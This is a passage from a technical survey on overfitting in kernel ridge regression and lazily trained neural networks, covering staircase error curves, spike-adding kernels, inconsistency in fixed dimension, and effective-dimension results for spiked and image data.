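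In simulations, Barzilai and Shamir fitted pure noise with the kernel (1 + t)³ and with the tangent kernel of a three-layer network. The error peaked several times as n grew, and the valleys between peaks deepened as d increased, in line with the 1/√d rate.

### From kernels to trained networks

The same noise calculation applies to lazily trained networks, with different kernel weights. The tangent kernel h_NT of a two-layer ReLU network has weight 0.25 at degree 1, 0.16 at degree 2, and a total of 0.25 across all degrees above 1. At d = 100 and n = 1,000, R_k is about 12,000, and the noise error of the infinitely wide network is about (0.10 + 0.08)τ². By Montanari and Zhong's bound, an NT model with 10,000 neurons differs from this limit by about 3% of the mean square of the labels, up to constants and logarithms.

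The kernel also determines how long the network needs to fit the noise. In the same example, the kernel matrix has eigenvalues of about 2.75 along the linear functions and about 0.25 elsewhere, so gradient descent learns a linear signal about eleven times faster than it fits most of the noise. If training stops early, the excess error can be small because the network has not yet fitted most of the noise, which would not be benign overfitting. A theorem on benign overfitting in trained networks therefore has to show that the training error and the excess error are small at the same time.

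Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2024), in *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, claim to show benign overfitting for networks of finite width and any bounded regression function f, with inputs uniform on the sphere. They compare a network trained on the sample with an identical network trained on the whole population, rather than with kernel regression. They separately bound how well the second network approximates f and how far the first network is from the second.

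The training-error half of the claim appears to be wrong. Park and colleagues bound the training error after time t by exp(−t/(4d)). If the labels are random signs, which their assumptions allow, the training error starts at 1. It initially falls at a rate of about 2/n, because the diagonal entries of the kernel matrix average 1/2. The bound requires a rate of at least 1/(4d), so n can be at most 8d, but another of their assumptions forces n to be at least about 90d. With that many examples, most of the noise would still be in the network's residuals when, according to the theorem, the excess error is small. The result therefore adds little evidence for benign overfitting in trained networks, and the comparison with the kernel limit remains the firmer basis.

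### Building the spikes into the kernel

In high dimension, the high-degree part of a dot-product kernel produces the spikes that absorb the noise. Haas and colleagues (2023) added such spikes deliberately by summing a smooth kernel and a narrow one. Tomasi, Anthoine and Kadri adapted the idea to quantum computing in *Benign Overfitting with Quantum Kernels* (2025).

A quantum kernel encodes each input as the state of a set of qubits, the units of a quantum computer, and measures the overlap between two such states. With many qubits, the states of different inputs barely overlap. The kernel matrix is then close to the identity, and the interpolator memorises the labels without learning anything. Tomasi and colleagues make use of this defect by adding a small multiple of such a kernel to a smooth one:

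k(x, z) + a·k(x, z)^q.

The smooth kernel k(x, z) comes from a circuit on a few qubits and equals 1 when x = z. Its power k^q corresponds to q copies of that circuit. For large q, k^q is nearly zero unless x and z almost coincide, so adding a k^q to k adds about a to the diagonal of the kernel matrix and almost nothing elsewhere. Interpolation with k + a k^q therefore gives nearly the same predictions as ridge regression with kernel k and penalty a.

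Their theorem says that, in any fixed dimension, the excess error tends to zero in probability if a shrinks more slowly than 1/n but at least as fast as some small power of 1/n, and q grows fast enough. The proof starts from the known result that ridge regression with a penalty of that size converges to the true function. It then shows that the interpolator's predictions approach those of ridge regression, because the spikes eventually become narrower than the distance between training points. The proof does not use the block spectrum, since the dimension does not grow.

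This is harmless overfitting in the strict sense, but the theorem assumes that the target lies in the function space of k. In their main example,

k(x, z) = Π_i cos²(c(x_i − z_i)/2).

Each factor equals (1 + cos(c(x_i − z_i)))/2, so for one-dimensional inputs the function space contains only linear combinations of 1, cos(cx) and sin(cx). For d-dimensional inputs, the space has dimension 3^d. An ordinary computer can evaluate this kernel directly, so the example does not depend on quantum hardware.

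In the simulations, the test error of the combined kernel fell towards the noise variance as n grew, while interpolation with k alone did not converge. These runs used q ≈ 10·log(n)·n^(6/d). With n = 500 and d = 7, q is about 12,800, and a fully quantum version with one qubit per coordinate and copy would need about 90,000 qubits. Computing k on seven qubits and raising it to the power q on an ordinary computer avoids the need for so many qubits. The rule gives a smaller q in higher dimensions, where random inputs are already far apart. At d = 100 and n = 1,000, it gives q ≈ 105.

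## Where interpolation does harm

Fitting noisy labels exactly does little harm when n lies well inside a step of the staircase. The harm is much greater when the target is so smooth that other methods reach a far smaller error, or when the input dimension stays fixed as the sample size grows.

### Smooth targets

For most targets in the staircase theorem the error never vanishes, so a test of whether interpolation matches the best possible method needs smoother ones. Zhang, Lu and Lin (2024), in *The Phase Diagram of Kernel Interpolation in Large Dimensions*, describe them by a source condition of order s:

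Σ_k E[f_k²]/ξ_k^s ≤ R,

where R does not depend on d. At s = 0 the condition bounds only the mean square of f, and at s = 1 it bounds the kernel norm. Since ξ_k is of order d^(−k), the degree-k part of f has a mean square of order d^(−ks) at most, so a larger s means a smoother target.

Let ℓ be the whole number below κ. For a fixed dot-product kernel with positive weight at every degree, Zhang and colleagues prove that the interpolator's excess error is of order

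d^(ℓ−κ) + d^(κ−ℓ−1) + d^(−(ℓ+1)s).

The first two terms are the noise error from the theory of benign overfitting, and the third comes from the part of f above degree ℓ. The lower bound assumes that the parts of f of degree ℓ and ℓ + 1 are as large as the source condition permits. At s = 0 the third term stays constant, which produces the staircase. For s > 0 the error tends to zero, except at whole-number κ, where the noise error peaks.

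These rates can be judged against a method that estimates all polynomials up to some degree m and ignores the rest. Estimating the degree-m coefficients adds an error of about d^m/n, and ignoring them adds at most about d^(−ms), so they are worth estimating only when n exceeds d^(m(1+s)). The interpolator, however, fits degree m as soon as n exceeds d^m. Between these two sample sizes, it adds more error by fitting these coefficients than it would by ignoring them, and its spikes add further error.

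Choosing the best degree for each n gives the optimal rate, up to an arbitrarily small power of d. Comparing it with the interpolator's rate gives the phase diagram:

| κ | Interpolation is optimal if 0 < s ≤ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | no upper limit | every s at κ = 0.4 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 − κ | 0.25 at κ = 0.75 |
| ℓ to ℓ + 0.5, with ℓ ≥ 1 | (κ − ℓ)/ℓ | 0.5 at κ = 1.5 |
| ℓ + 0.5 to ℓ + 1, with ℓ ≥ 1 | (ℓ + 1 − κ)/(ℓ + 1) | 0.125 at κ = 1.75 |

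Above the threshold, the interpolator still converges to f, but more slowly than the best method by a power of d. For κ > 0.5, the threshold is at most 0.5, and it shrinks towards zero as κ grows. Interpolation is therefore sub-optimal for every target that satisfies the condition at s = 1, the usual assumption in kernel theory. It is optimal only for targets so rough that no method does well.

The gap is large even at moderate sizes. With h(t) = e^t, d = 100, n = 1,000, noise variance 1 and the target f(x) = 1 + 0.1x_1, whose squared kernel norm is about 2, the formula with the effective penalty λ* gives an excess error of 0.19 for the interpolator. KRR with λ = 32 has an excess error of 0.013. Averaging the labels gives 0.011, because the linear part that the average misses has a mean square of only 0.01.

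### What a tuned penalty achieves

The value λ = 32 is d^0.75, which follows a general rule. Zhou and colleagues' 2026 work on product kernels gives the penalty and the resulting error of KRR for each s and κ. For s ≤ 1, tuned KRR reaches the optimal rate, as earlier work had shown for the sphere.

At s = 1 the error is of order 1/n up to n = d, stays at order 1/d until n = d², and then falls again. With d = 100, increasing the sample from 100 to 10,000 examples does not change the order of the error, since the linear part is too small to be worth estimating. Zhou and colleagues call these flat stretches a periodic plateau. They also use "multiple descent" to describe how the rate, written as a power of n, oscillates. The interpolator's error has peaks, but the order of the tuned error never rises as n grows.

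For s > 1, KRR does worse than the best method even with the best penalty, an effect known as saturation. Take s = 2 and n = d². The best method estimates only the constant part of f, with an error of 1/n = d^(−2), and leaves out the linear part, which adds no more than that to the error. KRR cannot suppress the linear coefficients without also shrinking the constant. If μ = λ/n, shrinking the constant adds about μ² to the error, and noise in the linear coefficients adds about 1/(dnμ²). The sum is smallest when both terms are of order 1/√(dn), or d^(−1.5). At d = 100, the error is 0.001 for KRR and 0.0001 for the best method, up to constants. Smoothness beyond s = 2 does not improve the rate of KRR.

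### Product kernels

All of these rates depend on the staircase of eigenvalues, which also occurs away from the sphere. Zhou and colleagues study products of one-dimensional kernels, one for each coordinate, with independent coordinates. If the eigenvalues of each one-dimensional kernel fall by a factor of order 1/d from one to the next, the product has about d^k eigenvalues of order d^(−k) for each k.

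The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x'‖²/(2d)) is an example when the coordinates are standard Gaussians. It is a product of d factors, one for each coordinate. At d = 100, a classical formula gives the eigenvalues of each factor as 0.990 · B^j for j = 0, 1, 2, …, with B = 0.0098. An eigenfunction of the product kernel picks one j for each coordinate, and its eigenvalue is 0.990^100 · B^k ≈ 0.373 · B^k, where k is the sum of the chosen j. There are 1, 100, 5,050 and 171,700 eigenfunctions with k = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

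| k | Eigenvalue | Total weight, Gaussian inputs | Total weight, sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.373 | 0.373 | 0.370 |
| 1 | 0.00366 | 0.366 | 0.370 |
| 2 | 0.0000359 | 0.181 | 0.183 |
| 3 | 0.000000352 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

The last column is for the same kernel on the sphere of radius √d, where it equals e^t/e. The two spectra are nearly the same, although the eigenfunctions are Hermite polynomials times a Gaussian factor for Gaussian inputs and spherical harmonics on the sphere. The proof uses only the eigenvalues, so the rates of tuned KRR carry over.

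The theorem requires λ, in the convention used here, to grow without limit. This excludes λ = 0 and every constant penalty, so the theorem does not establish the benign behaviour of the interpolator. Proving this would require showing separately that the high-degree part of the kernel matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, and that step does involve the eigenfunctions.

### When the dimension grows slowly

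In the polynomial regime, κ stays fixed. If d grows more slowly than any power of n, then κ tends to infinity and the data pass through more and more steps. Whether the noise error can still vanish depends on how far apart the steps are.

Step ℓ runs from about d^ℓ/ℓ! to d^(ℓ+1)/(ℓ+1)! examples, so its ends differ by a factor of about d/(ℓ + 1). The effective ranks then give a noise error of at most about

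2τ²√((ℓ + 1)/d)

at the best n within the step. This tends to zero as long as ℓ is much smaller than d, which holds when d grows faster than log n. For example, if log d = √(log n), then ℓ is only about log d. Interpolation can therefore be harmless in such dimensions, although only for values of n away from the ends of a step. When d is merely proportional to log n, the steps are a bounded factor apart and leave no room for a harmless sample size.

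Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro gave an example of this kind in *Overfitting Behaviour of Gaussian Kernel Ridgeless Regression* (2024), the first for a Gaussian kernel in a dimension that grows more slowly than any power of n. Their analysis relies on the formula with λ* and assumes without proof that the features behave like Gaussian variables. The regime is mostly of theoretical interest because, at d = 10,000 and ℓ = 9, the bound on the noise error is 0.06τ² but the best sample size is about 10^32.

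### Spikes that are too wide

In a fixed dimension the interpolator is usually inconsistent, meaning that it does not converge to f as the amount of data grows. Rakhlin and Zhai proved this in 2019 for the Laplace kernel in odd dimensions, even if the kernel's width depends on the data. In 2022 Buchholz extended the result to kernels whose function space is a Sobolev space of order β between d/2 and 3d/4, which contains the functions whose derivatives up to order β have a finite mean square. For the Laplace kernel β = (d + 1)/2.

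Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, give a geometric proof that shows what goes wrong. In the case that corresponds to kernels, it runs as follows:

1. Among n random points, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour is of order n^(−1/d). One way to interpolate the labels is to put a bump of about that width on every point.
2. A bump of width w has a squared norm of order w^(d−2β), because each derivative contributes a factor 1/w and the bump occupies a volume w^d. The n bumps together have a squared norm of order n^(2β/d). The minimum-norm interpolator can't have a larger norm, so on average it has about n^(2β/d−1) to spend at each training point.
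3. By Sobolev's inequality, a function with squared norm S near a point can change by at most about √(S·r^(2β−d)) within a distance r. With the S from step 2 this is a power of r·n^(1/d), so the function needs a distance of order n^(−1/d) to move away from a wrong label.
4. The error at a badly mislabelled point therefore persists over a ball of volume about 1/n. A constant fraction of the n points are like this, so the balls cover a constant fraction of the space.

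The spikes narrow as n grows, but only as fast as the gaps between the points. This is consistent with the results for high dimension because the constants in the argument depend on d, and spikes almost as wide as the gaps occupy almost no volume when d is large.

The theorem of Karhadkar and colleagues covers norms that measure the average p-th power of the derivatives for any p ≥ 1, with β between d/p and 1.5d/p, and it allows the noise level to vary with x. If an interpolator's norm is at most γ times the minimum, its excess error for large n is at least a constant times γ^(−pd/(pβ−d)). For d = 3, β = 2 and p = 2, this is γ^(−6), so doubling γ divides the lower bound by 64.

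Overfitting can do harm even when the fit is not exact. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) prove a similar lower bound for kernels in Buchholz's range. It holds for every function whose training error is a fixed fraction below τ² and whose norm is at most a constant times that of the interpolator. This includes gradient descent that stops too late and KRR with too small a penalty. With a further argument for the sphere, they show that overfitting with the tangent kernel of a ReLU network is inconsistent in any fixed dimension.

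### Changing the kernel's width

Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022) show in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* that tuning the kernel's width does not solve the problem, even though a narrower kernel has narrower spikes. They place N evenly spaced points on a circle, where the error can be calculated exactly.

Waves with frequencies i, i ± N, i ± 2N and so on take identical values at all N points. The interpolator cannot tell them apart, and it divides each component of the labels among them in proportion to their kernel eigenvalues G. Noise at frequency i therefore contributes an error proportional to

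Σ G² / (Σ G)²,

where the sums run over the indistinguishable frequencies. The ratio is close to one if a single eigenvalue dominates and small if many eigenvalues are similar. A narrow kernel has many similar eigenvalues, so it does little harm with noise. But it spreads the signal over the same frequencies.

For the Laplace kernel exp(−|x − x'|/σ), the sums have closed forms. The table gives the results for large N and a slowly varying target, as a function of the spacing between points divided by σ.

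| Spacing / σ | Noise error / τ² | Share of the signal lost | Total error if τ² = E[f²] = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

No kernel width brings the total below about 0.5. With a very wide kernel the fit joins neighbouring labels with straight lines, and with a very narrow one it is zero except for a thin spike at each point.

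Beaglehole and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for Gaussian, Laplace and Cauchy kernels on grids in any fixed dimension, for every nonzero target with a square-integrable derivative. This holds even if the kernel width depends on the labels. Their lower bounds on the noise error shrink exponentially as the dimension grows, so they are again compatible with the high-dimensional results.

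Interpolation is less safe than the evenly spaced grid suggests. On a grid, the noise error is at most τ² for every kernel, because Σ G² is at most (Σ G)². This bound can fail for randomly placed points, because two of them can lie very close together and have quite different labels. Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro studied the Gaussian kernel with random inputs in fixed dimension, under the same assumption as before, and found that with enough noise the interpolator is worse than always predicting zero, whatever the kernel width.

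### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by the limit of their excess error on noisy data as n grows. Overfitting is benign if the limit is zero, tempered if it is a positive constant, and catastrophic if it is infinite. For classification, overfitting is catastrophic if the method does no better than random guessing in the limit.

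For kernels, the formula with λ* turns this into a criterion on the eigenvalues. In that formula pure noise causes an excess error of τ²q/(1 − q). Suppose that the eigenvalues follow a power law, ξ_j = j^(−α) with α > 1. For large n the sums over j become integrals, and an integration by parts gives

Σ_j (ξ_j/(ξ_j + λ*))² = (1 − 1/α) · Σ_j ξ_j/(ξ_j + λ*).

At λ = 0 the sum on the right equals n, so q = 1 − 1/α and the excess error is (α − 1)τ². Mallinar and colleagues derive this constant and the two extreme cases. With eigenvalues such as 1/(j·log² j), the benign case that Bartlett and colleagues found, q tends to zero. With eigenvalues that fall at least as fast as j^(−log j), q tends to one and interpolation is catastrophic.

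| Kernel on d-dimensional data, fixed d | Eigenvalues decay like | Limit of the excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace, or tangent kernel of a ReLU network | j^(−(d+1)/d) | τ²/d |
| Gaussian | exp(−j^(2/d)) | infinite |
| Any of these with a fixed λ > 0, target in the function space | | 0 |

Mallinar and colleagues know of no familiar kernel with benign decay in a fixed dimension. They fitted pure noise on a sphere, and the results in all three rows of the table matched the predictions. The Gaussian interpolator's error began to grow at larger n in higher dimensions. In a separate test with independent Gaussian features and an exact power law, the test error at n = 1,024 was close to ατ², as the theory predicts.

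The predicted constant can be wrong for an actual kernel. In one dimension the Laplace interpolator approaches straight lines between neighbouring labels. At a fraction u of the way between two points its noise error is ((1 − u)² + u²)τ², which averages to 2τ²/3, the value in the first row of the grid table. The criterion with d = 1 correctly classifies the kernel as tempered, but it predicts an error of τ², which is 50% too high because sines and cosines of the same input are not independent Gaussian variables.

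Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum*, weakened the Gaussian assumption to independent features with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The number of features is finite but at least a fixed multiple of n. With high probability, the excess error then stays between two positive constants if the kernel's eigenvalues decay polynomially, and grows at least in proportion to n if they decay exponentially. The proof shows that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is at least of order nξ_n under polynomial decay but only of order ξ_n under exponential decay, so in the exponential case interpolation divides the noise by a much smaller number.

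The independence of the features matters for this comparison. With cosine features cos(jx), Cheng and colleagues found that the smallest eigenvalue fell far below nξ_n. The Laplace kernel on Gaussian inputs showed the same drop, but its test error stayed bounded, so the drop alone does not imply catastrophic overfitting. In their example of catastrophic overfitting, the tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer on a two-dimensional disk, the test error grew with n. They conclude that polynomial eigenvalue decay does not guarantee tempered overfitting.

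This counterexample is less clear than it looks. The polynomial decay of the tangent kernel's eigenvalues is a result for inputs on a sphere. Cheng and colleagues write the kernel as a function of ⟨x, z⟩ that is non-smooth only at ±1. For two points inside the disk, ⟨x, z⟩ never reaches ±1, so the kernel is infinitely differentiable there, like the Gaussian kernel. That smoothness could explain the growing error even if the eigenvalue criterion holds.

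### Interpolating networks

Mallinar and colleagues also tested trained networks, which the theory does not cover, and found that they overfit in the tempered way. They trained Wide ResNets, a type of convolutional network, to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and vehicles, with a fraction of the training labels flipped. When the networks fitted every label, the test error levelled off at a positive value as the training set grew, and this value rose with the fraction of flipped labels. The same happened with a small network trained to learn a constant function on a sphere in ten dimensions.

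With early stopping, by contrast, ResNets trained on photographs of the digits 0 and 1 approached zero test error as n grew, despite the wrong labels. In a regression experiment, a ReLU network trained on noisy labels came close to the best possible test error early on, but its test error rose as soon as the training error fell below the noise variance. The data sets were of moderate size, so the limit could differ for much larger ones.

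### Adding narrow spikes on purpose

The geometric argument rules out benign overfitting only for functions whose norm is close to the minimum in a fixed Sobolev space. Haas and colleagues avoid it by changing the kernel as n grows. They add a small, very narrow Laplace kernel to an ordinary smooth one:

k(x, x') + ρ_n · exp(−‖x − x'‖/σ_n).

As in the quantum kernels that borrowed the idea, the narrow term acts as a ridge penalty, here of size ρ_n.

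The theorem holds in every fixed dimension and for very general input distributions, provided the smooth kernel can approximate any continuous function. The excess error tends to zero if ρ_n tends to zero while nρ_n⁴ grows without limit, and if σ_n is smaller than n^(−2/d) by slightly more than a logarithmic factor. The exponent is 2/d because the closest pair among n random points is about n^(−2/d) apart, much closer than typical neighbours. With d = 2 and n = 1,000, typical neighbours are about 0.03 apart and the closest pair about 0.001, so the condition requires a width σ_n of about 0.00006.

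With a suitable ρ_n, the error for a target with β derivatives is of order n^(−2β/(2β+d))·log² n. This is the classical optimal rate up to the factor log² n, so fitting the noise exactly worsens the rate by at most that factor. The combined kernel can have the same function space as an ordinary Laplace kernel, but its norm penalises spikes much less. Two kernels with the same function space can therefore have very different test errors.

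Haas and colleagues carried the idea over to neural networks by adding a fast, shallow oscillation to the activation function, which corresponds to a narrow spike in the tangent kernel. They trained a two-layer network with 20,000 neurons and activation max(u, 0) + 0.014·sin(100u + π/4) on 15 noisy points on a circle, using a parametrisation that keeps training close to the kernel regime. A plain ReLU network overfitted harmfully. The modified network fitted all the labels with a test error near the optimum, and deleting the sine term after training left a smooth function close to the true one. The neurons' oscillations add up near the training points and cancel elsewhere.

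## Data that are not spread evenly over a sphere

The staircase theorems assume inputs that are uniform on a sphere, which gives every polynomial degree a single eigenvalue. Real inputs lack this symmetry. In photographs, for example, smooth patterns of light and dark vary far more from image to image than fine detail does. Some other distributions produce the same staircase. When the input directions have unequal variances, a smaller "effective dimension" can replace d, and the steps and peaks can occur at different points.

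### Two conditions in place of symmetry

*Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* proves that the staircase occurs for any input distribution and kernel that meet certain conditions, mainly hypercontractivity and a spectral gap.

Hypercontractivity concerns the leading eigenfunctions of the kernel. Every combination g of them must satisfy

E[g(x)^(2k)] ≤ C_k · (E[g(x)²])^k

for each whole number k, where C_k does not grow with d. Such a function cannot owe its size to a few rare inputs. Suppose that an eigenfunction is zero except on a set of probability 1/1000, where it equals √1000. Its mean square is 1, but its fourth moment is 1,000. A sample of 500 examples misses the set entirely about three times in five, and KRR then learns nothing about the function, however large its eigenvalue. Low-degree polynomials on the sphere behave much better. By a classical inequality,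 the fourth moment of a polynomial of degree ℓ is at most 9^ℓ times the square of its second moment, for every d.

On the sphere, the proof uses the fact that the squares of all harmonics of one degree add up to the same number at every point, so no training example has more influence than another. In general, the proof instead uses hypercontractivity, which implies that the largest sum of squared eigenfunctions among n examples is at most about n^(1/k) times the average, for any k. This is enough to show that the strong eigenfunctions remain nearly perpendicular on the sample. The same bound helps to show that the weaker eigenfunctions contribute nearly a multiple of the identity to the kernel matrix. This also requires the weak part of K(x, x) to be almost the same at every training input.

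The spectral gap concerns the eigenvalues ξ_1 ≥ ξ_2 ≥ … near the sample size. For some m, n must satisfy

(Σ_{j>m} ξ_j)/ξ_m ≪ n ≪ (Σ_{j>m} ξ_j)/ξ_{m+1}.

The left inequality ensures that KRR fits the first m eigenfunctions with almost no shrinkage, despite the penalty from the weak ones. The right-hand side is the effective rank r_m, which must far exceed n, as in the theory of benign overfitting. For h(t) = e^t on the sphere with d = 100, cutting after the linear functions gives 71 ≪ n ≪ 7,200.

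Only the theorem for random features needs a gap. Without one, KRR partly fits the eigenfunctions near the cut, and the error no longer falls in clean steps. The theorem for KRR still requires n to lie well above m and well below r_m for some m. No such m exists if the eigenvalues follow a fixed power law j^(−α) with α > 1, because r_m is then only about m/(α − 1).

The Boolean hypercube, where each coordinate is independently +1 or −1, meets the conditions. Flipping the sign of the same coordinate in both x and x' leaves ⟨x, x'⟩ unchanged, so the eigenfunctions of a dot-product kernel are the products of distinct coordinates, such as x_1x_2x_3. All products of k coordinates share an eigenvalue. At d = 100 there are 100, 4,950 and 161,700 products of degrees 1, 2 and 3. The sphere has close to the same number of eigenfunctions at each of these degrees, so the steps come at about the same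 sample sizes.

The same function can have a different degree on the cube than on the sphere, though. On the cube, x_1³ equals x_1, so KRR learns it with slightly more than d examples, whereas on the sphere its degree-3 part takes about d³. Results for the cube also require an extra condition on the kernel's eigenvalues at the highest degrees. There is only one product of all d coordinates, so a kernel that gave it any appreciable weight would have one very large eigenvalue at degree d. Sufficiently smooth activation functions avoid this.

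### How far rotation invariance restricts a kernel

The two conditions are hard to check when the eigenfunctions are unknown. Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021), in *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*, avoid eigenfunctions altogether. Their inputs are x = Σ^(1/2)W, where Σ is any covariance matrix and the entries of W are independent, either standard Gaussian or bounded. The kernel may depend on the lengths of the two inputs and on their inner product, which covers Gaussian and Laplace kernels and the tangent kernels of fully connected networks. The theorem measures the sample size against the effective dimension

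d_eff = (sum of the eigenvalues of Σ) / (largest eigenvalue of Σ),

so that now n = d_eff^κ. If all directions have equal variance, d_eff = d.

For a dot-product kernel, the inner product of a new input with any training input, divided by the sum of the variances, is at most about 1/√d_eff. Cutting the kernel's power series after degree m therefore leaves a remainder of order d_eff^(−(m+1)/2). The fitted function is a sum of n kernel functions, so the combined remainder vanishes once each is much smaller than 1/n, which happens when m + 1 > 2κ. This leaves a polynomial of degree at most ⌊2κ⌋ (2κ rounded down), so the method cannot do better than the best such polynomial with any penalty, including zero. If the kernel also depends on the lengths of the inputs and these vary, expanding that dependence doubles the possible degree.

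The bound is loose because it treats the entries of the kernel matrix one at a time. Kaushik and colleagues tightened it in 2025 for dot-product kernels on Gaussian inputs with any covariance, using the matrix technique that shortened the proof for the sphere. Their result applies to targets that are sums of a fixed number of functions, each depending on a single direction of the input.

| κ | Uniform on the sphere | Gaussian, any covariance (2025) | General, rescaled to a sphere (2021) | General, not rescaled (2021) |
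|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.75 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

Each entry is the highest degree that the theorems do not rule out for a kernel method. The 2025 bound is ⌊4κ/3⌋, and Kaushik and colleagues conjecture that the true limit is ⌊κ⌋, as on the sphere. The bound equals the conjectured limit for κ between 1 and 1.5 and between 2 and 2.25.

The short proof for the sphere is hard to extend to other data because it relies on a special property of Gegenbauer polynomials, that averaging a product of two of them gives back the same polynomial, scaled down. Hermite polynomials, the natural choice for Gaussian inputs, have this property only approximately. Given x, ⟨x, x'⟩/√d has variance ‖x‖²/d, which is close but not equal to one, so the Hermite polynomials of even degree do not average exactly to zero. These small averages add up over n² matrix entries.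 Kaushik and colleagues prove that a Hermite expansion cannot give a better limit than ⌊4κ/3⌋, even when all directions have equal variance.

When the variances are equal, the length and direction of a Gaussian vector are independent, and the direction is uniform on the sphere. The older polynomials therefore apply to the directions, which reduces the degree of the kernel-matrix approximation to ⌊κ⌋. Nobody has found suitable polynomials for unequal variances.

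Simulations suggest that the staircase appears in more settings than the proofs cover. Donhauser and colleagues fitted 2x_1³ without noise, using a Laplace kernel and three kinds of input: Gaussian, Gaussian rescaled to a sphere, and bounded with unequal variances. The position of the steps depended only on d_eff. At small κ the kernel did no better than the best linear fit.

A rotation-invariant kernel treats all coordinates alike, so removing irrelevant ones can help. Donhauser and colleagues predicted house prices from 372 examples with 107 features, adding features one at a time in order of usefulness. The test error first fell and then rose. The interpolator and tuned KRR had nearly the same error throughout, which suggests that the error came from the limits of the kernel rather than from noise.

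### Spiked covariates

The theorem with d_eff shows only what a kernel method cannot learn. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020) determines the error exactly in a simpler case. In its spiked-covariates model, d_0 of the d directions have variance V ≥ 1 and the others have variance 1. The input's components in each group of directions are uniform on a sphere. The target depends only on the d_0 high-variance directions, called the signal directions.

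If the kernel function h takes the inner product divided by the squared length of an input, V·d_0 + d − d_0, then a linear function of one signal direction has an eigenvalue of about

h'(0)·V / (V·d_0 + d − d_0) = h'(0) / (d_0 + (d − d_0)/V).

The last denominator lies between max(d_0, d/V) and twice that number, so the paper defines

d_eff = max(d_0, d/V),

which agrees with the ratio of Donhauser and colleagues up to a factor of two. A product of k signal coordinates has an eigenvalue of order d_eff^(−k), and n times that eigenvalue must exceed the kernel's own penalty before KRR can learn the product. Accordingly, the theorem is the old one with d_eff in place of d. If n lies between d_eff^ℓ and d_eff^(ℓ+1), and not too close to either, KRR with any bounded penalty has the limiting error E[(P>ℓ f)²].

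The simulations used d = 1,024 and d_0 = 16. For three values of V, the sample sizes at which the steps occur are roughly:

| Variance V | d_eff | Quadratic part, d_eff² | Cubic part, d_eff³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1.05 million | 1.07 billion |
| 8 | 128 | 16,400 | 2.1 million |
| 512 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |

The target had parts of degree 2, 3 and 4 with equal mean squares, and the largest sample for KRR was 100,000. At V = 1 this sample size is below d², so according to the limit theory KRR learns nothing. At V = 8 it should learn the degree-2 part, which is a third of the target's mean square, and at V = 512 nearly all of the target. The measured errors followed this pattern, and the curves for different V nearly coincided when plotted against log n/log d_eff.

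At V = 512, KRR does almost as well as it would if the signal directions were known in advance. The inputs vary so much more along these directions that the others hardly affect the inner products. KRR has not identified the signal directions, since the kernel is the same as before. The same effect hurts performance when the target depends on a low-variance direction, because a linear function of such a direction has an eigenvalue V times smaller.

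For finite width, d_eff also replaces d in the approximation theorems, so the RF and NT models no longer need the same number of parameters. An RF model needs more than about d_eff² neurons to represent a quadratic, and an NT model needs more than about d_eff, but each NT neuron still has d parameters. At V = 8, RF therefore needs more than about 16,400 parameters and NT more than about 128 × 1,024 ≈ 131,000. In effect, only N·d_eff of the Nd parameters in an NT model with N neurons count. RF also did better than NT at equal parameter count in the simulations, which used about a million training examples to make sampling error small.

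### Images with noise in selected frequencies

The spiked model may explain why kernel methods do well on some image data sets despite the staircase. Most of the variance of an image is in its low spatial frequencies, meaning the coarse pattern of light and dark, and the label also depends mainly on them. If this explanation is right, adding variance in the high frequencies should raise d_eff and hurt kernel methods more than networks that can learn which directions matter.

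*When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* tests this by adding high-frequency noise to the training and test images of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing in ten classes with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. On the original images a two-layer network, the RF and NT models and their kernels had similar accuracy. As the noise grew, the linearised models and the kernels lost accuracy much faster than the network.

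The supplement to *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* reports the same experiment on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cats, with 10,000 training and 2,000 test images. The network was more accurate than KRR with the tangent kernel by 0.6 percentage points without noise, and by 4.5 points when the noise vector was three times as long as the image vector. At that level, noise made up about 90% of the squared length of the noisy image. With 2,000 test images, each accuracy is uncertain by about one point, so the first gap could be due to chance but the second is unlikely to be.

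A further experiment replaced the lowest frequencies with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance. The strong directions then carried no information about the label. On the full ten-class CIFAR-10 data, a small convolutional network and its tangent kernel gave:

| Images | Convolutional network | Its tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.7% | 77.6% |
| 1.5% of frequencies randomised | 84.7% | 58.2% |

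The kernel lost 19 points and the network lost 3. This fits the idea that a kernel does well only if the target depends on the high-variance directions. The support for the theory is indirect, because convolutional kernels are not rotation-invariant and the spiked model does not cover them. The experiments do not estimate d_eff for any image data set, so they test only the direction of the effect.

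### Variances that follow a power law

Real data rarely divide into two groups of directions. The variances in images fall off gradually, roughly as a power law. Wortsman and Loureiro (2025) studied Gaussian inputs whose j-th direction has variance

σ_j = j^(−α)/d_eff, with d_eff = Σ_j j^(−α),

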